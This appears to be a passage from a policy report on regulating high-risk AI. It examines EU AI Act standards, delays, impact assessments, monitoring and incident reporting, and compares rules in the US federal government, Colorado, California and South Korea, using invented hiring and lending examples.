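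This gives committees of experts considerable influence over what the law requires in practice. The European Ombudsman investigated how open and inclusive the process was. In a May 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she acknowledged that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work and what part its officials play in the committee.

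The European Commission's first request for standards, made in May 2023, set a deadline of 30 April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. The Commission also had to revise the request because it predated the final text of the Act. By October 2025 the delay was serious enough for emergency measures. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes two of them: publishing standards without the usual formal vote and having small groups finish the drafts. These measures save time but give outsiders such as unions and consumer groups fewer chances to influence the text.

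The first standard approved under the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reported that it was still open for public comment in late 2025. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that the consumer organisation ANEC had taken part from the start. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. The Commission's citation of the standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

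EN 18286 will help the software company organise its work, but it cannot establish whether 94% is accurate enough. Its legal effect is also slightly odd, because Article 40 attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements for the system itself, in Articles 8 to 15, whereas the quality management duty is in Article 17. A paragraph added by the AI Omnibus refers to a presumption for both sets of rules, so the legislators evidently thought that standards could cover both, but they did not change the original wording.

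The other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft that lets the provider decide what risk is acceptable, went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The German body, DIN (2026), collected comments from 11 September to 11 November. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part covers logging, also went out for comment in May. As of early December, the Commission does not seem to have cited a standard for any of the requirements on the system itself, including data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

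EN 18286 took about a year to get from public comment to the Official Journal. At that pace, the risk management standard would arrive in autumn 2027, weeks before the first high-risk duties apply. The emergency measures may shorten the process. If standards are not published, the Commission can issue its own common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity. But in July 2026 the European Union listed these specifications as late.

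### Notified bodies

The approval of assessors is also running late. Some member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating their AI authorities, including those that approve the assessors, known as notified bodies.

The law did not define the categories for which a state can designate a notified body until July 2026. A new Annex XIV assigns a code to each kind of product and to each of three kinds of biometric system: remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. Other codes describe the technology, such as systems that process text or images, generative AI, and "emerging" technologies, which include AI agents. A body competent to assess an image classifier in a medical scanner may know little about agents, and its designation should now make that clear. To save time, the Omnibus lets a body apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law,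 if the product law provides for such a procedure.

Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can check compliance with the AI Act's requirements before being designated under the Act. An authority must already have assessed them against certain of the Act's conditions, such as those on independence and competence. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

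The AI Omnibus does not make clear what happens after that date. Its preamble describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If so, the power would end about six months before the duties for products begin, and would be useful only to manufacturers who wanted an early assessment. The binding article sets a deadline for the application but does not say that the power then expires, so bodies with pending applications will probably rely on the article.

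The interim powers do not cover the biometric systems in Annex III. Without standards, the provider of an emotion recognition system has to use a notified body designated under the AI Act. If a provider could find neither standards nor a designated body in December 2027, it could not lawfully sell a new system except under the exceptional permissions.

### The postponement

The duties for listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The AI Omnibus delayed the duties for listed uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for products by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than these two dates, but the legislators preferred fixed dates.

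The postponement also affects systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect. Under Article 111, the rules apply to these systems only if their design later changes significantly. Recital 177 of the original Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The European Union has now clarified that a system counts as already on the market once its first unit is sold. If the software company sells one copy of the ranking system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers for years without a conformity assessment.

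Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so the town council that ranks applicants for gardening jobs would eventually get an assessed system. The retail chain might use the unassessed version indefinitely, although data protection and anti-discrimination law would still apply to it.

Few software companies can leave a product unchanged for long, because customers want new features and developers of language models withdraw old versions, forcing companies to switch. But the exemption still gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid large improvements, including ones that would make the system fairer.

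Supporters of the delay argue that the duties could not have worked in August 2026. Companies would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and perhaps redo their files when the standards appeared. National authorities might have interpreted the same words differently, and some countries had no authority for companies to consult. The European Union concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much to be justified.

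This argument is persuasive for biometric systems and for products, whose providers may depend on outside assessors who were not yet in place. Requiring a certificate that nobody can issue effectively bans new systems, which the legislators did not intend.

The argument for delay is less persuasive for the ranking system, because its provider needs no notified body and standards are optional. The provider has known the text of the requirements since July 2024. It does not need a European standard to write honest instructions, keep logs, test whether the system overlooks people with foreign diplomas, or register. The legislators could have started these duties on time and postponed the rest, or told authorities to be lenient about fines in the first year. Either course would have left companies with some uncertainty, but the delay leaves applicants without these protections for another sixteen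 months, and for longer wherever a company sells an old version unchanged.

Companies take part in drafting the standards whose lateness justified the postponement, and some of them benefit from it, because those that prepared for August 2026 paid early for work that their competitors could put off. There is no evidence that any company deliberately slowed the drafting, but industry will be able to cite the postponement as a precedent the next time standards are late. The preamble to the AI Omnibus says that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time to avoid further delays, but the law does not say what happens if it fails. The duties would then apply on 2 December 2027 even without standards, unless the legislators postponed them again.

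## Rights assessment, monitoring and incident reporting in the EU

The provider is responsible for conformity assessment, most of which takes place before the first sale. Other articles of the AI Act cover the system's use by deployers, such as banks, town councils and retail chains. Some deployers must assess the system's effects on people's rights before using it, and every deployer of a high-risk system must supervise it. The provider must keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents.

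### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27, in the amended text set out by Osborne Clarke, covers the uses listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure. Public bodies must carry out an assessment for all these uses, and so must private organisations that provide public services, such as private schools. Other companies must do so only if they use AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. A commercial bank must therefore assess its credit-scoring system, but not the software it uses to rank applicants for its own jobs.

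The assessment has six parts. An invented bank that buys software to score applications for consumer loans might fill them in like this:

- How the bank uses the system: Customers apply online for loans of up to €20,000, and the software estimates how likely each is to default. The bank approves applications below 4% automatically, and a loan officer decides the rest.
- Period and frequency: Daily from January 2028, for about 3,000 applications a month.
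- People affected: Applicants and their households, particularly recent immigrants, young adults and people with irregular incomes.
- Specific risks of harm: The provider's instructions warn that the software is less reliable for people with under two years of credit history in the country. In the bank's own test on old loans, it predicted that 9% of these borrowers would default, but only 5% did. Some applicants would lose a loan they could repay, or turn to a more expensive lender.
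- Human oversight: Four trained loan officers read an applicant's documents before seeing the score. They may overrule it and must record why.
- Measures if the harm occurs: Loan officers decide applications from people with short credit histories without the score until the provider corrects the error. The head of lending can suspend the system, and a refused customer can ask for a review by someone who did not handle the application.

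This bank did more than Article 27 requires. The article does not require a bank to run a test on old loans, consult applicants or conclude that the risks are acceptable. A bank could have filled in most of the assessment's headings by writing "some groups may be disadvantaged, and staff will remain vigilant".

The bank must send the completed template to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the financial supervisor. This is a notification, so the bank can start using the system without waiting for a reply. A public authority must also enter a summary of its assessment in the EU database, but the bank does not have to publish anything.

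The duty applies to the first use, and the bank must update the assessment when any part of it is out of date. In similar cases, the bank may rely on an earlier assessment or one carried out by the provider. This saves work, but a provider's assessment will probably contain little information about this bank's customers.

The bank would almost certainly have to carry out a data protection impact assessment too, because credit scoring evaluates people in a way that seriously affects them. The original Act said only that the rights assessment should complement the data protection one, whereas the AI Omnibus lets the bank reuse material from it. The two overlap considerably, since both describe the process, the risks to people and the safeguards. The data protection assessment is stricter in some ways, because the organisation must consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate,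 and must consult the data protection authority before processing begins if it cannot reduce a high risk. But many of these assessments concentrate on leaks and storage periods, so a bank that copied one would learn little about who is wrongly refused a loan. The AI Office's template for the rights assessment, which must allow for this reuse, was still a draft in November 2026.

### What every deployer must do

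The retail chain that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs does not have to carry out a rights assessment, but it has duties under Article 26, including assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Here, authority would mean that a recruiter may invite a low-ranked applicant without asking a manager, and support presumably includes enough time to read applications. The Act leaves staffing to the deployer. The AI Omnibus weakened the general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, but the European Commission explained that training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems would remain. The experiments discussed later examine whether trained overseers notice errors.

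If the chain controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. For example, an online form that accepts only domestic school certificates would give the system poor data about immigrants, even if the provider had built the system well.

The chain, like the provider, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If an applicant complains in the seventh month, the chain may already have lawfully deleted the record of how the system scored her.

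Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives. This rule does not cover job applicants, but a separate one requires deployers to tell people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them. Neither rule requires consent, although member states may give workers stronger rights.

The chain also has the duties described earlier to monitor and suspend the system. To find discrimination, it may need to know which applicants are disabled or belong to an ethnic minority. The AI Omnibus allows deployers to process such sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission. The new provision expressly does not oblige deployers to look for bias, so the chain can choose not to use the permission.

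Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. This avoids duplication, but those rules exist largely to keep lenders solvent, and a credit-scoring system that wrongly refuses reliable borrowers harms the borrowers more than it threatens the bank's solvency.

### The provider's monitoring plan

Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, rather than only wait for complaints. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the requirements it met before sale. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so it must exist before the system goes on the market.

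Suppose that the ranking system's declared recall, the share of well-qualified applicants it finds, is 70%. In one quarter, 10,000 people apply and the system shortlists 1,000, of whom recruiters judge 700 to be well qualified. The company cannot calculate recall from these figures, because nobody has read the other 9,000 applications. Under its plan, recruiters therefore read a random 200 of them without seeing the scores. They find 10 well-qualified people, or 5%, which suggests that the system missed about 450 in all. Recall would then be 700 out of 1,150, or about 61%.

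That looks like a decline, but 200 applications is a small sample, and the true figure could still be 70%. If recruiters read 1,000 and again found 5%, the company could be fairly confident that recall had fallen. Monitoring this thoroughly takes a lot of recruiters' time, and the Act requires only a monitoring system "proportionate" to the technology and its risks.

Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems, such as the chatbots applicants use to write their CVs.

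The provider uses the findings in its risk management, because Article 9 requires it to evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring. In this case the company would look for the cause, and might retrain the system or warn customers in the instructions. If the system no longer met the requirements, the company would have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Retraining could require a new conformity assessment if it amounted to a substantial modification.

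Much of this depends on data that only deployers have. Deployers must inform the provider "where relevant", but that wording does not clearly require the chain to have recruiters read 1,000 rejected applications. The company would need to put that requirement in the contract. Providers of police systems have a harder task, because the duty excludes sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities.

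The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The AI Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Union argued that uniform conditions should exist only where strictly necessary, and that providers could then adapt monitoring to their own organisation. This reasoning has some merit, since a tumour detector and a CV ranker need different plans. But a binding list of elements could have required every plan to compare results between groups, for example, while leaving the methods open. The guidance may also appear only three months before the first high-risk duties apply, when careful providers will already have written their plans.

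Manufacturers of products such as medical devices may add the AI elements to the monitoring plans they already have, if the result protects people equally well. Financial institutions may do the same for their credit-scoring and insurance systems.

### Which incidents providers must report

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the member state where they occurred. Under the definition given earlier, every kind of harm must be serious to count, except a breach of the EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights. Read literally, the definition would therefore cover unlawful discrimination against a single applicant.

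The duty to report a serious incident also applies when the AI system contributed to the harm only indirectly. The Commission published draft guidance on this in September 2025. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), a wrong medical analysis counts even if the harm follows only from a doctor's later decision, and so does a loan refusal based on a flawed AI assessment. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour among the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction. If indirect contributions did not count, the duty would hardly ever apply to systems that only advise a person, which include most hiring and lending systems.

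The provider must report the incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days at most. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which can mean the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three member states at once. To meet these limits, the provider may send an incomplete report first.

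The reporting time limits start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The reference to the deployer may cover only cases in which the deployer reports the incident itself because it cannot reach the provider. A cautious provider would still count from the day the deployer noticed the incident.

Where other law already requires equivalent reports, the AI Act requires providers of listed systems to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins give the example of critical infrastructure, where EU cybersecurity law has its own reporting rules. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices. If software misses a fracture and the patient suffers serious harm, the manufacturer reports this under the device rules. The manufacturer must also report under the AI Act if the software misses fractures more often in one ethnic group, in breach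 of anti-discrimination law.

Breaches of rights are harder to report than injuries because the provider has to make a legal judgement, often against its own interests. A patient's death is easy to agree on, but whether a system that ranks job applicants has discriminated unlawfully may depend on whether the employer can justify the criterion it used. A provider that reports a breach also gives its customers' rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Some providers will probably decide that they found only a statistical difference, not unlawful discrimination.

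The guidance could help here, but the Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025. It consulted on a draft until 7 November 2025, and the final version had still not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reviewed progress after the AI Omnibus was published in late July 2026. The examples above therefore show how the Commission was inclined to read the law, but they are not binding.

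### One incident, day by day

Suppose the software company first sells the ranking system in January 2028, after the high-risk duties have begun. In February the company releases an update that causes the system to misclassify parental leave as unemployment.

On day 0, an analyst at the retail chain notices that the system has shortlisted 9% of applicants who took parental leave and 24% of those with similar qualifications who did not. Most of the applicants who took leave are women. The chain suspends the ranking and immediately informs the company, then the authority. Its recruiters go back to reading applications in the order they arrive.

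On day 1, the company saves a copy of the February version and all the logs it holds. Its last day to report is day 15, counting from the chain's discovery.

On day 3, the company's engineers finish a test with 200 pairs of CVs that differ only in whether one period is labelled as parental leave or as work. The CVs with parental leave score 14 points lower on average. The company now has good reason to think the system caused the difference, so it can no longer wait until day 15. It sends the authority an incomplete report the same day.

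The engineers could correct the error within hours, but the company must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It works on a copy and tells them before replacing the live version.

On day 6, the company finds the same pattern at customers in two other member states. This may now be a widespread infringement, so it reports to the authorities there by day 8.

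The authority in the chain's country must take appropriate measures within seven days of the first report, which means by day 10. Because the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the bodies that protect those rights, such as the national equality body. It must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it acts.

Later in the month, the company completes its report by adding a risk assessment and a description of the correction it has made. It must also decide whether the corrected version needs a new conformity assessment.

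Article 73 does not require anyone to notify the women whom the system ranked too low or to reconsider their applications. They could sue under anti-discrimination law, but only if they learned what had happened. The equality body may take up the matter now that it knows.

### What authorities can then do

A market surveillance authority can demand full access to the provider's documentation and its training and testing data. It can get the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other checks have not been enough. If the authority lacks information about another firm's general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

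Bodies that protect fundamental rights can see this documentation too, and can ask for a technical test if the documents do not show whether a breach occurred. Under the AI Omnibus, they request the documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. These bodies can still ask a company directly where other laws allow it.

Article 79 applies when an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority evaluates the system and, if it breaks the rules, orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further sales, while recall also stops existing customers from using the system, which for an online service could mean switching off their access. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less where product law sets a shorter limit. If the company does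 not act, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. The other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If none of them objects, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must act as well. Otherwise, the Commission decides within six months whether the measure is justified.

The AI Office alone supervises some providers, mainly those that build a system on a general-purpose model developed by themselves or another company in their group, and those whose systems form part of very large online platforms. Exceptions include regulated products and banks. Providers supervised by the AI Office report serious incidents to it. It can inspect their premises, order them to keep data and explain their systems, and accept binding commitments from them. National authorities normally still supervise these providers' customers. If a large AI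 developer built a ranking system on its own model and sold it to a retail chain, for example, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority would supervise the chain.

Authorities must be in place to use these powers. At the time of the Future of Privacy Forum's review, Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of a single point of contact, and Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had done so provisionally.

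### Fines

Breaches of most duties for high-risk systems carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a retail chain with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and those somewhat larger, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a software company with a turnover of €4 million could pay no more than €120,000. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

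The list of duties that carry the €15 million fine includes the deployer's duties in Article 26, but not the rights assessment in Article 27, the monitoring in Article 72 or the incident reports in Article 73. Latham & Watkins state that a failure to report can cost a company €15 million or 3% of turnover. That may be right indirectly, because the list includes the duty to have a quality management system, which must include procedures for monitoring and reporting. But this may not cover a company that has a good procedure and fails to follow it once. Such a company could still face a penalty, because member states must lay down penalties for every infringement, but the amount could differ between countries.

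The AI Omnibus closed the gap only for companies supervised by the AI Office. The Office can apply the €15 million or 3% limit to a breach of any applicable provision, and can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply with certain orders. The retail chain also faces the higher fine if it hides an incident, because its duty to report is in Article 26. A bank that never carries out a rights assessment faces only whatever penalty its own country has set.

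### Have the monitoring and reporting duties already begun?

The AI Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems, and Articles 26 and 27. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which has no application date of its own, so the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 formally applies to them.

For regulated products, the original Act delayed the product route and "the corresponding obligations in this Regulation" until August 2027, wherever in the Act those obligations were. The AI Omnibus deleted that phrase. Read literally, it made monitoring and incident reporting for products apply a year earlier and the other duties a year later.

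Some sources support the earlier date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* records both duties as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in products such as medical devices, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still shows that date. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says generally that the AI Omnibus does not change the dates of obligations it does not specifically address. Those obligations would seem to include incident reporting.

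Others assume that these duties were delayed along with the other high-risk obligations. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for incident reporting on listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Pinsent Masons (2026), writing before the AI Omnibus was adopted, included monitoring and incident reporting among the high-risk obligations that legislators had agreed to delay. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026, but it predates the AI Omnibus, so it does not show whether the date later changed.

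Articles 72 and 73 seem to apply from the later dates, because they cover only high-risk systems and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. A provider also cannot sensibly monitor whether its system still meets requirements that do not apply yet. In the preamble, the legislators explained that the machinery rules reflecting these two articles should apply by August 2028 to match the other high-risk rules, which suggests that they expected all the high-risk rules to start together.

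Article 111 provides the strongest support. It exempts systems from everything in the Act except the prohibitions if they were sold before the high-risk rules apply and have not changed since. For listed systems, those rules apply from December 2027, so every listed system on the market today was sold before they apply. So even if Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, it is hard to find a provider it binds.

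On the other hand, the legislators amended both Article 72 and the list of dates in the same law, and could easily have added Chapter IX to the list. Only the Court of Justice can give a final answer. Until December 2027, a provider whose hiring software discriminates probably has no duty under the AI Act to report the discrimination, and a provider that keeps selling an old version unchanged may have no such duty after that date either.

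## Rules in the United States, South Korea and other jurisdictions

The EU's high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, but some comparable rules already apply elsewhere. US federal agencies have had to take precautions with their riskier AI since April 2026. South Korea's AI Basic Act and California's rules on risk assessment both took effect in January 2026. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI but repealed it before it took effect. Brazil's bill has not become law, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty does not yet have enough ratifications to enter into force. US state laws on frontier developers regulate the makers of the most capable models rather than particular uses of AI.

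### The US government's own AI

No general US law requires private companies to assess the AI they use, but the federal government has rules for its own use. The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued them in April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. The memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster but to take minimum precautions with "high-impact" uses. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and remains the governing policy. Its high-impact rules do not bind the intelligence agencies, and it creates no rights for the public.

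A use is high-impact if the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, health, safety or access to a job or loan. Vought listed fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding on benefits and screening job applicants. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a use does not meet the definition. The agency must publish a summary of that conclusion, which the chief AI officer can reverse at any time.

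Before using high-impact AI, the agency must test it. If the vendor keeps its model secret, the agency can query the system and study the outputs, or send the vendor test data and get the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the AI with the existing process and covers the AI's data, costs and potential effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and an official then signs it to accept the risk.

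Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it for harm and for changes in its data or setting, train the staff who operate it, and offer the people affected a human review and an appeal "when appropriate". It must reassess the system after a significant modification, which can include a change in the conditions of use. This is broader than the EU's "substantial modification", which requires a change to the system itself. But agencies have no deadline for reporting incidents.

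Agencies can avoid the precautions in two ways. Small, short pilot programmes are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, but the agency must still apply the precautions where practicable. The officer can also waive a precaution for a particular system after finding that applying the precaution would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. An agency that neither complies nor has a waiver must stop using the AI, but faces no fine.

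### What agencies did by the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these precautions. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) counted more than 3,600 AI uses in agencies' public inventories for 2025, of which 445 were high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information. These gaps do not prove that agencies broke the rules, because agencies began publishing the inventories in January, before the deadline, and may have tested systems without recording the tests.

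After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in every field for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published an update nor replied.

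Some agencies removed the high-impact label instead. The Department of Energy did so for two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, which seems reasonable for general office software. Other removals are more doubtful. Among the uses Brookings could match across two years of inventories, 175 that the Biden administration had classed as risky were still labelled high-impact, and 32 were not. Those 32 included machine-learning tools that sort threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

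Agencies also listed 110 uses that they had presumed high-impact but then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. She thought it was much easier to tell whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would cover more harmless tools, but it would give officials less room to argue that a risky tool is not high-impact.

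The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes the changes. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used a licence-plate reader operationally since September 2025, but now listed it as a pilot and deleted the fields on precautions, all of which had read "in-progress". Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label without explanation from a tool that checks travellers' identities, and deleted its description of the tool's precautions.

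Other changes were more encouraging. The department reclassified one airport screening tool as high-impact. ICE retired a tool that screened job applicants' résumés, as well as Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated how likely noncitizens were to abscond. It is unclear whether the OMB rules contributed to these retirements.

In September the Department of Homeland Security adopted a new internal directive that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, quotes critics who object that a waiver needs no independent review, public notice or expiry date. A waiver must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should continue to protect the minimum precautions. But M-25-21 contains no ban on surveillance, so it does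 not prevent the department from waiving its own.

### Is a ranking tool the "principal basis" for hiring?

In August 2026 the federal personnel office published its view of how M-25-21 applies to recruitment. Its director warned in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) that agencies might be making hiring slower and worse by avoiding AI. He accepted that agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if it screens or ranks applicants. But he argued that the AI's output is generally not the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the application, would reach the same result from the original documents, and records a justification based on them. If officials only ratify the AI's output, the use is high-impact even though a human formally decides.

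This is stricter than requiring a human to approve the result. But the agency decides whether its own officials' reviews are independent, and it has less work to do if it decides they are. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who welcomed the clearer instructions. He was most concerned that a tool could summarise and recommend candidates, and so strongly affect who gets the job, without any of the minimum precautions.

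Ranking makes the test particularly hard to meet. Suppose a federal agency used the software from the earlier example, and an official carefully read the 50 highest-ranked applications. The official's judgement might justify the choice among those 50, but the software would be the only reason for rejecting the person in 900th place. By Kupor's reasoning, the agency should then treat the use as high-impact. In the EU, the ranking software would count as high-risk anyway.

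### Colorado repealed its law before it took effect

Neither of Colorado's two AI acts is in force in December 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed the first, SB 24-205, in May 2024. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the act would have required companies that developed or used high-risk AI to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination and to tell the attorney general if they found it. They would also have had to assess the AI's impact, run a risk-management programme, and give consumers notices and explanations. Unlike Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, the assessment duty would have covered ordinary private employers such as the retail chain.

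Polis signed the act with reservations and asked the legislature to revise it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts that legislators could not agree on a revision in their regular 2025 session. They later postponed the act's start date from February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI challenged the act in court on constitutional grounds, and the US Department of Justice intervened on its side. A federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*.

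On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, SB26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, citing as examples the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its AI Act. The EU's delay may have made it easier for Colorado to weaken its rules.

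Colorado's new act applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) lists transparency, documentation and consumer rights as its main elements, and says xAI's lawsuit could still delay it. People can ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration of a decision (Mondaq, *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*). But companies no longer have a duty of care to avoid discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

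The right to a review is valuable to a rejected job applicant, who would be offered only an explanation under the EU's AI Act. But this right helps only people who suspect that something went wrong and ask for a review. The 2024 act would have required the employer to look for discrimination before anyone complained.

### California regulates AI through privacy law

California's rules are regulations under its consumer privacy act, so they apply to businesses that process personal information and are large enough to fall under the act. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but only the part on risk assessments applies so far. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply with a second set of duties from 1 January 2027.

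A business must assess the privacy risks before it starts certain activities, such as selling personal information or using automated technology to decide on someone's job, loan, housing, education or health care. It must weigh these risks against the benefits, and the stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits. It must review the assessment every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. For activities that began before 2026, it has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

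By April 2028, businesses must send the agency a summary of their assessments and an attestation that they completed them. The agency will not routinely see the full assessments, but it can ask for one before then. The rules do not require anyone to publish anything, report incidents or monitor how accurate a system is.

The second set of duties gives consumers notice, access to information about the decision, and a right to opt out or, in some cases, to appeal to a human. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* summarises these as "opt-outs and appeals of major artificial intelligence (AI)-based decisions". They apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter understands the ranking, considers other information and has the authority to change the result, the retail chain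 falls outside these duties. As with Kupor's test, the outcome depends largely on whether the recruiter does this in practice.

### South Korea has a law in force but no fines yet

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026 (US International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). Article 32 sets safety duties for "high-performance" systems, while Articles 33 to 35 deal with "high-impact" systems (Stimson Center, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). A system can fall into both categories.

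High-impact AI is AI that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in one of the areas the Act lists, which include drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loans. A business must work out for itself whether its system qualifies, but it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for confirmation. If it qualifies, the business must manage the system's risks, be able to explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records.

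Under Article 35 of the Act, businesses need only try to assess effects on basic rights in advance, although the law firm Shin & Kim lists an impact assessment among the Act's requirements. Public bodies must give preference to products that have had an assessment. This gives companies a commercial reason to do one if they sell to the government, but little reason if they sell only to private employers.

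These duties apply to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that the Act also applies to companies abroad. A software company that sold its ranking system in Seoul would be covered, but a retail chain that only used the system on its own applicants would probably count as a user and have no duties.

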